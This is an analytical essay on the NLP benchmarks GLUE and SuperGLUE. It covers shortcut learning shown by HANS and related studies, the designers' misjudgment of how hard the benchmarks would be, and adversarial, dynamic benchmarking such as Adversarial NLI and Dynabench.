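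The cues are still in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, a 2026 paper on SNLI, again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when a language model, rather than a crowdworker, had written it.

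### HANS and the question of who paid whom

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. One is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89 per cent of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a system can handle those with a second shortcut about negation. That leaves 128 of the 393,000 training examples from which a system could learn that word order matters.

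The researchers built a test set called HANS, in which such rules fail half the time. Take this pair:

- Premise: "The actor was paid by the judge."
- Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge."

The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", because the money went from the judge to the actor. A system using the shortcut still answers "entailment", because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The judge was paid by the actor". The hypothesis now follows, so the shortcut gives the right answer. Both premises contain exactly the same words, so only a system that uses their order can get both questions right.

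The actor might also have paid the judge on another occasion, so it is debatable whether the first pair is a contradiction or unproven. HANS labels both cases "non-entailment", so the distinction doesn't affect the label.

The set has 30,000 examples, which a program generated from 30 sentence templates. They cover three versions of the shortcut:

| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
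|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues trained three networks on MNLI alone and fine-tuned a fourth, the smaller standard version of BERT, on the same data. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment", but they mostly scored below 10 per cent when it was "non-entailment", where guessing would give 50. BERT did better on some templates, scoring 49 per cent on clauses that follow "if" or a similar word, like the one in the table. But it scored 0 per cent when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the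 judge".

People found HANS fairly hard as well. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent and three linguists averaged 97. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels (75 and 77 per cent), so they were evidently not using the shortcut.

The researchers then retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS. The retrained model did very well on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with treating a GLUE score as evidence of understanding, because the MNLI score barely reflected a very large difference in the two models' ability to tell who had called whom.

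The retrained BERT had learned more than the templates, but it had not fully learned the grammar. When the researchers withheld certain sentence types from the extra training, BERT still handled some of them, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0 per cent on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow. It had apparently learned a new shortcut from the other passives, that the answer was always "non-entailment".

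Other research had found that the version of BERT tested on HANS could match verbs with their subjects, so its errors on HANS don't show that it knew no grammar. McCoy and colleagues thought that BERT had the relevant information but that training on MNLI had done little to make the model use it. Anna Rogers, a computational linguist, similarly told Quanta Magazine that after fine-tuning, BERT models a particular task, or even a particular dataset, rather than language in general.

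### From 77 per cent to a coin toss

Niven and Kao (2019) began *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* with a result that seemed too good. In the task, a system is given a claim and a reason and picks which of two unstated assumptions connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

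BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, against an average of 80 for people without training. Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, which makes the task impossible to do properly, yet BERT's best run still scored 71 per cent from the two assumptions alone. The word "not" was part of the explanation. When only one assumption contained it, that assumption was right 61 per cent of the time across the whole dataset, but only 52 per cent of the time on the test questions, so BERT must have been combining many weaker cues.

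To remove the cues, the researchers added a copy of each question with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the assumption that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right one. Each assumption was then right once and wrong once, so its wording no longer helped a model choose. BERT's best run dropped to 53 per cent and its average to 50, the score expected from random guessing.

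Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That seems fair for this dataset, but it had only 1,210 training questions, and 77 per cent was the best of 20 runs, with a median of 71. More importantly, the task is not part of GLUE or SuperGLUE. The other two studies tested MNLI, which makes up a ninth of the GLUE score. The three experiments therefore show that shortcuts can produce a high score, and partly did on MNLI, but not how much they raised the GLUE average. They are even weaker evidence about SuperGLUE, which doesn't include MNLI, although some systems trained on MNLI before attempting SuperGLUE's inference tasks.

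### What the diagnostic set added

GLUE included a diagnostic set to help check whether models understood language. The designers made each sentence pair by changing a real sentence as little as possible, and where they could, they made several pairs with different labels from the same sentence. Counting shared words therefore helps a model little. When models passed the human score on GLUE, the best score on the diagnostic set was still only 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people.

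Systems had improved a lot on double negation, but they could do worse than chance on sentences with "or" and on inferences from the general to the specific. This suggests that they had learned rules that gave the wrong answer in those cases.

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set but merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label. The correlations, multiplied by 100, were 23.0 for BERT, 38.0 for BERT++ and 77.0 for crowdworkers. BERT++ had trained on MNLI first, so it apparently learned something useful from MNLI's examples despite their cues. By 2021 DeBERTa was only about ten points behind people on the set, compared with 39 for BERT++. That is good evidence that later models improved at inference itself, since nobody can do well on these questions by reading only the hypothesis. The remaining gap also means that a model could pass the human score while people still did better on a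 more careful test of the same skill.

Wang and colleagues chose the phenomena in the set because they found them interesting, and they warned that results on it would not reflect performance in ordinary use. They offered it for comparing models and analysing errors, "not as a benchmark". If a model scores 0.42 and a person 0.80, that does not mean the model understands about half as much English.

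### Bowman's replies

Bowman accepted much of the criticism. He told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that GLUE's training data contained many shortcuts that "will really help", but that "no single 'cheap trick'" would solve all of GLUE. He thought BERT had "learned something substantial about language" but was "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way".

Both halves of his verdict are reasonably well supported. The nine tasks differ in format and source, and a cue that reveals MNLI's labels doesn't help a model judge whether a sentence is grammatical. There was also direct evidence that BERT used relevant knowledge in at least some cases. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT drew on the right everyday facts when answering common-sense questions, and that it was more accurate where that knowledge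 was present. HANS supports the other half of his verdict.

Two years later his worry was different. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers had become so wary of hype that they were now understating what systems could do. His main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who had added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. Scores collapsed, and people went on citing the result for years as a flaw of neural networks in general. One prizewinning 2020 paper, by HANS co-author Tal Linzen, cited it in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems". But newer systems coped much better:

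| System | Year | F1 on SQuAD | F1 with distracting sentences, harder version | F1 with distracting sentences, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Bowman points out that errors had roughly halved by 2019, but the table also shows that the weakness remained. The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score on the harder version by 20 points, not much less than the 23-point drop for BERT.

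Out-of-date evidence was common. Bowman took a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT. Readers of that literature would be comparing new models' successes with old models' failures. Old and new models can perform very differently, as BERT and DeBERTa did on WSC.

He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well below the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The HANS paper follows this rule. McCoy and colleagues named their models, BERT was close to the state of the art in February 2019, and they stated openly that they had built the test around particular mistakes. Citing BERT's 0 per cent as evidence about a 2021 model would break the rule, and citing it about a current model would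 be worse. All the shortcut failures described above come from systems released by 2019, so they are evidence about what the GLUE scores of that period meant, but little evidence about what today's models can do.

A higher benchmark score also does not prove that a newer model has lost an old weakness. BERT's MNLI score changed little when its behaviour on HANS changed completely, so researchers have to rerun the test for that weakness on the newer model.

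Bowman had a stake in the debate as a designer of both benchmarks, but his objections to understating models' abilities were mostly practical. He argued that a company that finds its language system useful will not believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about bias too. He also thought society would prepare badly for more capable systems if experts played down the existing ones.

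Part of the dispute is about the word "understand". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a network trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. Bowman finds this convincing under that definition, but notes that it can't be used to predict how well such a network will do on text-only tasks. GLUE and SuperGLUE scores therefore could not be evidence for or against the argument.

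### Can any set of tasks stand for language understanding?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that even passing every task without shortcuts would not show that a system has general language understanding. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Their objection is about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

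They give several reasons for thinking that GLUE and SuperGLUE don't:

- The designers chose tasks that were available and practical, without a theory of which skills make up understanding. Pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond the literal words, is largely missing.
- The tasks mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. The first is fairly self-contained, so a test could cover a good deal of it, but the second has no limit.
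- Everything is text, and all of it is in English. People also rely on their surroundings and on a sense of what the other person is thinking.

Nobody defined the range of abilities that GLUE's tasks were meant to sample, so nobody can say how far a good score should generalize. SuperGLUE's designers more or less conceded this when they declined to list the skills involved. This is a stronger objection than the point that a finite test cannot contain all of language, which applies to every test. A driving test covers only a few roads, but we can still learn something from it about how a person will drive on others, because the examiner picks roads that resemble them.

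Raji and colleagues are less fair on some details. They say GLUE's tasks were chosen from about 30 proposals by other researchers, but those proposals were for SuperGLUE. They also say that the tasks neglect negation, without mentioning that GLUE's diagnostic set has separate categories for it. That set is close to what they recommend instead of general benchmarks, which is test items designed systematically to show where systems fail. However, GLUE's designers left it out of the widely quoted score.

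The designers' stated aim was also more modest than the one critics attacked. GLUE was meant to "spur development of generalizable NLU systems" (NLU is natural language understanding), and SuperGLUE to provide a "hard-to-game measure of progress" towards such systems. Raji and colleagues accept that such a suite can show whether a model generalizes across the tasks it includes. By that standard, passing the human scores showed that one pretrained network, with minor additions, could learn to do eight or nine rather different tasks about as well as the crowdworkers, which no system could do in early 2018. When models passed the human score on GLUE, Wang and colleagues wrote that there was still "substantial scope for improvement" towards its larger goals, but that the benchmark could no longer measure that improvement.

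In a talk in late 2019, Bowman set the higher goal of building a network that "already understands English when it starts learning a new task" and needs only enough examples to learn what the possible answers are. The systems that surpassed the human scores had not reached this goal, because they had trained on the full datasets. GPT-3 had not trained on the full datasets, but it still scored far below humans on SuperGLUE.

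The objection has outlasted both leaderboards, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) still cites it. It applies best to how other people used the scores. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft announced that DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE, a lead of a tenth of a point on eight tasks in written English, "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

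## Why did the designers misjudge the difficulty?

The designers mainly misjudged how quickly models would improve. They measured difficulty against the systems they had at the time, and better pretraining then raised scores on nearly every task at once. Three other explanations account for less. The selection rules kept out harder tasks, the average score hid that only a few tasks still had much headroom, and the public leaderboards attracted effort that used up the headroom sooner. Arguably, the designers made no forecasting error, because they gave no date and wanted tests on which researchers could make progress.

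### The gap depended on the baseline

SuperGLUE's designers kept only tasks on which BERT scored far below humans, so the 18.3 points of headroom reflected the weaknesses of one model. Some of those weaknesses came from BERT's training rather than its architecture. RoBERTa, which kept the architecture but changed the training, had fixed many of these before the SuperGLUE leaderboard opened.

The baseline was also weaker than it had to be. Wang and colleagues left multi-task learning, then the leading method on GLUE, to future work. They also generated no extra training examples for the Winograd schemas, and gave this as a likely reason BERT did worse on that task than their simplest baselines. In slides from the summer of 2020, Bowman wrote that the team had filtered the candidate tasks with "BERT-base", the smaller of the two BERT versions. This may be loose wording, since the paper has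 "BERT-based", but if it is accurate, the team filtered tasks with a weaker model than the baseline in the results table.

Choosing tasks on which a model scored low also favors tasks on which it did badly by chance. Chance can affect scores a lot when the sample is small. On CB, a task about judging whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause, BERT++ scored 95.7 on the 57 development questions, less than two points below the human score, but only 87.6 on the 250 test questions.

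Building a test also takes time. Seven months passed between BERT's release and the SuperGLUE paper, and another three before the leaderboard opened. By then, BERT was no longer the best system. Bowman (2020), in *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, asked whether models were "improving faster than our ability to build hard evaluation sets".

Screening tasks against BERT does not seem to have made models close SuperGLUE's gap sooner, though two suites are too few to settle the matter. The main evidence is GLUE, whose designers chose tasks with a reputation for being unsolved and did not screen them against any model. GLUE's gap at launch was about the same size as SuperGLUE's, yet models closed it in 14 months, compared with 20 for SuperGLUE.

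### One method raised nearly every score

Averaging nine tasks should make a benchmark score hard to raise if the tasks improve separately, because a gain on one task raises the average by only a ninth as much. In the GLUE designers' own experiments, the tasks mostly did improve separately.

Wang and colleagues added CoVe, a set of word representations from a network trained to translate English into German, to their simplest network. This raised the score on MRPC, a paraphrase task, by three points but lowered MNLI by six, so the average hardly changed. Adding attention instead raised MNLI by about three and a half points but lowered STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, by nearly seven, and the average stayed at 63.9. Anyone looking at these results could reasonably have expected progress to require several different advances.

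BERT then improved eight of the nine tasks, by between 4.5 and 27 points. The table below splits GLUE's headroom into the contribution of each task. If people score $h_t$ on task $t$ and the best machine scores $m_t$, the contribution of that task is

$$c_t = \frac{h_t - m_t}{9}.$$

The figures are calculated from results in the GLUE paper and *Human vs. Muppet*. A negative figure means the machine was ahead.

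| Task | Designers' best baseline | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 3.64 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MRPC | 0.26 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| STS-B | 2.16 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| QQP | −0.42 | −1.19 | −1.24 |
| MNLI | 2.01 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| QNLI | 1.27 | −0.17 | −0.51 |
| RTE | 3.86 | 2.61 | 0.94 |
| WNLI | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Total headroom | 17.02 | 6.53 | 3.19 |

BERT alone removed 10.5 of the 17 points. A standard formula from statistics shows why an average of related tasks can move so suddenly. If the gains on $T$ tasks are equally variable and have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as unpredictable as the average of

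$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for GLUE, but if it were 0.5, nine tasks would give only as much stability as 1.8 independent ones.

The designers built GLUE to favour models that share knowledge across tasks, but they expected models to gain that knowledge by training on several tasks together. Bowman told Potts in 2023 that there had been a big push to focus GLUE on "multitask learning from scratch", and that the team decided only at the last minute to allow any technique.

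Shortly after finishing GLUE, Bowman and about a dozen others spent six weeks in one room at Johns Hopkins University, looking for multi-task methods that would raise the scores. They wrote a paper about the work, and the first venue they tried rejected it. If the team had judged GLUE's difficulty by how hard it was to make progress this way, GLUE would have looked very hard.

Shared progress does not explain everything. BERT gained nothing on WNLI, GLUE's Winograd task. MT-DNN later made its largest gain on RTE by also training on the labels of other tasks. On SuperGLUE, RoBERTa scored at least five points higher than the designers' baseline on seven tasks but only 0.4 points higher on WiC, the word-sense task. Shared progress is still the best-supported of the five explanations, because the published results show the gains task by task, and those gains account for most of the headroom that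 models used up.

### The rules left few hard tasks to choose from

SuperGLUE's tasks had to be too hard for the systems of the time but manageable for most educated people, and fewer tasks meet both conditions as models approach human performance. The tasks also needed public training data, simple formats and automatic scoring, which narrowed the choice further. The need for automatic scoring excluded some text-generation tasks, for example, because the usual measures of generated text do not match human judgments well.

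Of the 30 or so proposed tasks, only about six made it into SuperGLUE, because two of its eight were versions of GLUE tasks.

Two rejected candidates show how narrow the range had become:

- **Empathetic Reactions** asks how much empathy and distress a text expresses. BERT's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the official ratings for empathy and 0.55 for distress. The crowdworkers managed 0.45 and 0.35.
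- **Discovering Ongoing Conversations** asks whether one snippet from a play continues another. BERT scored 88.4 on a balanced version, while the designers found the task hard for people because the snippets were short and in early English.

According to Bowman, by late 2020 pretrained transformers outperformed non-experts on nearly every language-understanding task with simple outputs. A benchmark made of other such tasks would therefore probably not have lasted much longer.

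It is less clear which rule mattered most, but GLUE's diagnostic set suggests that requiring public training data limited difficulty more than requiring a simple format did. The set also has a simple format and automatic scoring, but experts wrote it and it has no training set. T5 scored only about one point below people on SuperGLUE as a whole, but ten points below them on this set. One item asks whether "I ate pizza with some friends" implies "I ate some friends". It does not, but in another item with the same structure, "I ate pizza with olives" does imply "I ate olives".

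SuperGLUE's designers tried to make training data scarce, as Nangia and Bowman had recommended. But they also let teams use almost any outside data, public or private, so teams could make up for a small training set with related examples from elsewhere. One exception was WiC, for which the rules banned the dictionary data the labels came from. WiC was also among the slowest tasks to improve. The ban may have contributed, though doubtful labels are an equally plausible reason.

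Looser rules might have produced a harder test that nobody used. In 2018, researchers at Salesforce released decaNLP, which recast ten tasks as question answering, including summarization and the translation of English into database queries. GLUE's designers called decaNLP's goal more ambitious but "less immediately practical". Bowman told Potts that decaNLP drew a couple of early attempts, but it looked really hard and the field did not take it up.

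His later proposals suggest which of the old rules he regretted. In 2020 he wrote that a better test might need human accuracy above 99 per cent and more than 100,000 questions. It would need that many because differences between systems shrink near the top of the scale. He expected a rise from 98.7 to 98.9 to mean as much as a rise from 70 to 74 once had. With 100,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two such systems is about 0.05 points, so a gap of 0.2 would be clear. With the 146 questions in SuperGLUE's Winograd task, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

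Bowman thought creating such datasets was feasible but "slow, expensive, risky work". SuperGLUE's designers had relied on existing data to avoid those risks. The rules limited the difficulty, but they were more a deliberate trade-off than a mistake.

### A few tasks held most of the headroom

In May 2019, crowdworkers outscored MT-DNN, then the best system on GLUE, by 3.2 points overall. WNLI alone contributed 3.4 points, more than the whole gap. On the other eight tasks, MT-DNN was slightly ahead, with an average of 86.2 to the crowdworkers' 85.9. Much of that lead came from QNLI, where the model was scored on the revised test, so it is safer to call the two level.

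WNLI has only 146 test questions, so each correct answer adds 0.076 points to the GLUE score. Correcting 42 of MT-DNN's 51 wrong answers would have closed the gap between machines and people on GLUE, with no improvement on any other task.

The remaining headroom was also larger than the average suggested, because machine leads on some tasks cancelled human leads on others. To remove that effect, count a task as zero wherever the machine is ahead:

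$$H^{+} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\; h_t - m_t).$$

By this measure, GLUE still had 5.6 points of headroom in May 2019 rather than 3.2. SuperGLUE had 1.2 points left in January 2021, when the DeBERTa ensemble's overall score was half a point above the human score.

SuperGLUE's headroom was less concentrated at launch, but still uneven. Of the 18.3 points, Winograd schemas contributed 4.5, COPA 3.3, and MultiRC and ReCoRD 2.5 each. These four tasks made up 12.7 points, and the other four made up 5.6. The Winograd contribution was the largest but also one of the least certain, because the task was scored on only 146 questions. Chance could easily shift a score like BERT++'s by eight points either way, which would move the benchmark score by one point.

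GLUE's headroom was uneven at launch too, although nobody could see this in 2018 because there were no human scores yet. RTE, CoLA and WNLI accounted for nearly two-thirds of it. On QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, the designers' baseline was already 3.75 points above the score that crowdworkers later got. QQP therefore never had any headroom by the official measure, but this does not prove that the task was easy, because the crowdworkers had poor instructions.

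The average explains why GLUE's last few points disappeared so quickly, but not how models got that far. The gap shrank from 17.0 points to 3.2 without any more correct answers on WNLI. The average did not mislead Nangia and Bowman, who had worked out the human scores. *Human vs. Muppet* described WNLI as the one striking exception to a small gap on most tasks, and concluded that GLUE had little headroom left. The average was more likely to mislead leaderboard visitors who looked only at the overall score.

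### Leaderboards attracted effort

GLUE's designers wanted the benchmark to attract attention. Bowman explained in his slides that researchers from outside language processing were increasingly testing their methods on language tasks, but did not always choose important unsolved problems. GLUE gave them data, baseline code and a single score. Bowman later compared his team's role to selling shovels to gold miners.

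There is plenty of anecdotal evidence of competition. Potts said that many researchers had papers rejected for not having the best GLUE score, and Bowman thought this might have happened to him. Endicott (2021), in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that Google's entry took the lead on SuperGLUE on January 5, 2021 and that Microsoft overtook it a day later. Microsoft's single model had passed the human score the week before, so the lead probably changed hands twice in about eight days.

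But the decisive methods did not come from the leaderboards. Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017. According to Quanta Magazine, several groups independently began to pretrain whole networks on unlabelled text in early 2018, before or around the time GLUE appeared. RoBERTa, which accounted for 13 of the 18.3 points, came out before SuperGLUE's leaderboard opened, so that leaderboard cannot explain it either. Competition on GLUE may have encouraged the work on RoBERTa, but companies also had commercial reasons to improve their models. Microsoft, for example, planned to build DeBERTa into the language models behind Bing and Office (Microsoft, 2021).

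DecaNLP is a rough comparison, since it came out at about the same time as GLUE but had no leaderboard of the same kind, and few researchers worked on it. It was also harder than GLUE, so we can't tell how much of this neglect was due to the lack of such a leaderboard. Competition probably led models to pass the human scores sooner, perhaps by months, but there is no good way to tell how much sooner. Of the five explanations, competition has the weakest support.

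### Was it a forecasting error?

The designers have a reasonable defence. Apart from one remark that they later removed, they did not predict in their papers how long the tests would last. They were right that the systems they had tested could not solve GLUE, and that further progress would need better pretraining and transfer between tasks. Their stronger claim, that SuperGLUE would require substantive innovations, is more doubtful, given how much of T5's gain came from making the model larger.

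They also had to avoid the opposite mistake of making a test too hard to be useful. Potts recalled that when he and many of his colleagues first saw GLUE, they thought it would probably be too hard. The designers wanted systems at many levels of ability to be able to improve their scores, and they succeeded. GLUE separated successive generations of models. A system that simply averaged word vectors scored 58.9, the best of the older sentence encoders scored 66.2, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.5.

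Bowman has defended the project on roughly these grounds. He told Potts that he had hoped for "a long gradual slope", with room for many kinds of progress. He said the work took place "in a pretty short period of time", but he thought the hope "did largely pan out".

That is fair to the benchmark but generous to its designers' expectation. The benchmark left room for gradual progress, but not much. Bowman's recollections also count against the view that nobody had expected anything in particular. He described BERT's result to Quanta Magazine as the "oh, crap" moment (the magazine softened the wording). A few months earlier, he had still wrongly assumed that human-level scores were far away, even if he never published that expectation.

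The mistake was easier to excuse in 2018 than in 2019. When GLUE came out, there was little evidence of how quickly one method could raise scores on a whole suite of language tasks. By July 2019 the designers had seen this happen, yet they still expected the last few points on RTE and the Winograd schemas to be difficult. They had also identified a shortage of training data as one reason these tasks were hard. Other researchers could fix that shortage without solving the underlying problem of language understanding, by borrowing labels from a related task or generating more examples with a program. They had already begun to do so on both tasks.

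## How does dynamic benchmarking work, and does it keep tests hard?

Dynamic benchmarking updates a test in rounds as models improve. Usually, people write new questions that the best current model gets wrong. This method produces hard tests. Eighteen months after one such test came out in 2019, the best models still answered only about half of its later questions correctly. But the questions depend on which model people were trying to fool, and there is less evidence that they measure language understanding better than ordinary questions do.

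### Filtering questions by program

A program can also select hard questions. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced this method, adversarial filtering, with *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in an everyday scene. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) reprints an item in which a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and in one of the three wrong endings she is in the crowd, watching the dancers. A program wrote the wrong endings, and a committee of models screened out the ones that were too easy to spot. The screening removes many shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first.

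The screening models were older than BERT, which appeared two months after SWAG and nearly solved it. Zellers and colleagues then built *HellaSwag* (2019) in the same way, but used stronger models to write and screen the endings. They concluded that benchmarks should "adversarially co-evolve" with the best models. Filtering has to be repeated whenever a much better model appears, and it is limited to the candidates a program has produced.

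### Letting people try to fool the model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave the writing to people. They used natural language inference, with the same three labels as MNLI. One round goes as follows:

1. A crowdworker receives a short passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and writes a hypothesis that deserves that label.
2. The current model labels the pair, and the worker sees how likely it rated each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
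3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label. A third person settles any disagreement between them, and the team discards the example if the writer's label loses.
4. The team sets aside some of the verified model errors as the round's development and test sets. It trains a stronger model on the remaining examples, including those that the old model got right, and this becomes the model to fool in the next round.

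In one example, a news story describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the chanting, but the model answered "neutral". The worker suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. The last three rows of the table give each model's accuracy on the test questions after training on all three rounds and on older inference data. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

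| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to guides |
| Model to fool | BERT | a group of RoBERTa models | a stronger group of RoBERTa models |
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
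| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages, their error rate kept falling, to 6.9 per cent in round 3. The overall rate rose slightly in that round, but only because the passages were more varied. The workers also changed their methods. More than a third of the round 1 examples that the team analysed depended on numbers, often dates and ages, compared with less than a fifth in round 3.

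The low test scores can mislead, because each test set contains only questions that the target model got wrong. BERT therefore scored exactly 0 on round 1 before it trained on the new examples. The RoBERTa models that workers faced in round 3 scored about 20 per cent on that round's test, well below chance, even though they had agreed with the workers on more than four-fifths of all attempts to fool them. A model that scores 44 on Adversarial NLI could be much more accurate on ordinary text.

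Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It scored 46.3 per cent on round 2 and 42.8 per cent on round 3, within three points of its scores with the passages. On MNLI, removing the premise lowered its score by about 31 points. They took this to mean the new questions were so hard that reading the passage hardly helped. Poor training examples do not seem to explain the low scores, since a RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI reached 86 per cent on MNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores were about ten points above chance, so some cues to the answers remained in the hypotheses.

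The researchers wrote that they had designed Adversarial NLI "to last longer" than earlier datasets, and that they could always collect another round if it did not. The early results support this expectation. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, April 2021) reported that the best models still could not exceed 50 per cent on rounds 2 and 3, although XLNet had scored 50.7 on round 2. GPT-3, without fine-tuning, was barely above chance. SuperGLUE, by comparison, had lost nearly all its headroom within six months. These results are all more than five years old, so they show that Adversarial NLI outlasted its first wave of models but are weak evidence of how hard it is for a model released in 2026.

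### Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues turned the procedure into a public website, Dynabench, where anyone could try to fool a current model. To argue for it, they cited the designers' remark that GLUE was beyond current methods, then pointed out that GLUE had "saturated within a year" (a slight exaggeration) and that models already topped the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Yet the same kinds of models failed simple tests built to expose shortcuts. Kiela and colleagues proposed directly measuring how often a model makes mistakes when people interact with it.

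The site opened with four tasks. A validated error is a model mistake that other people have confirmed.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The researchers also used the tasks to test ways of collecting examples. For sentiment analysis, some workers invented sentences and others edited sentences from real reviews, which produced more varied examples. For hate speech, the researchers trained and supervised a small group of analysts instead of hiring crowdworkers. In the later rounds, the analysts also changed about half of their entries just enough to flip the correct label. The final model scored 94 per cent on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which suggests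 that its training helped with more than these analysts' examples.

Kiela and colleagues read the error rates as proof that language processing was "far from solved". Their rate for inference, 33.2 per cent, is hard to accept as it stands. Nie and colleagues had reported 9.5 per cent, and the fourth round of Adversarial NLI had apparently added only about 1,000 examples to the 169,265 in the first three, too few to explain the increase. The two teams must have calculated the rate differently. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that the rates for the four tasks are not comparable with each other, because the target models and interfaces differed.

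The team expanded the platform over the following year. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs uploaded models in the cloud and records their accuracy, speed, memory use and robustness. If old models stay available, the platform can also run them on new questions, which makes it easier to compare results across rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for setting up new tasks on the site. Some of Dynabench's creators, working with other researchers, also used its software to test whether adversarial collection works as intended.

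### A test built from one model's mistakes

The main critics included one of the people who had built GLUE. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that existing benchmarks were "broken", but argued that adversarial collection avoided the causes. They set out four criteria for a good benchmark:

- It should be valid, so that a system can score well only if it has the skills the task requires. The questions must cover the whole range of relevant language and be free of shortcuts.
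- Its labels should be reliable. Annotators should correct careless mistakes and either remove questions with more than one reasonable answer or accept several answers. Whether eating a burrito entails eating a sandwich, for instance, depends on what you call a sandwich.
- It should have enough statistical power to detect small differences, which takes far more questions once systems are near the top of the scale.
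- It should discourage harmful social biases, for example by reporting separate bias tests alongside the main score. SuperGLUE required teams to run such a test, but most papers left out the result.

Adversarial collection does little for the last three, and Bowman and Dahl thought it could make validity worse. If the target model already handles negation well, workers will rarely fool it with negation, so the test will contain little negation. A later model could then get worse at negation without scoring lower.

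They also pointed out that a new model can rise to the top by being "different without being better". Suppose models A and B each get 10 per cent of ordinary questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores 0. B's score is

$$1-\frac{P(\text{A and B both wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong})}=1-\frac{0.01}{0.10}=0.90.$$

B looks 90 points better than A, although the two are equally accurate.

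The Adversarial NLI results show a milder version of this. RoBERTa leads BERT by 5 points on MNLI and by 16 on round 1, where workers had tried to fool BERT. Its lead is less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, where they had tried to fool RoBERTa. XLNet scores below RoBERTa on MNLI and round 1 but above it on rounds 2 and 3. The models' low scores could explain why the gaps shrank, but not why XLNet moved ahead.

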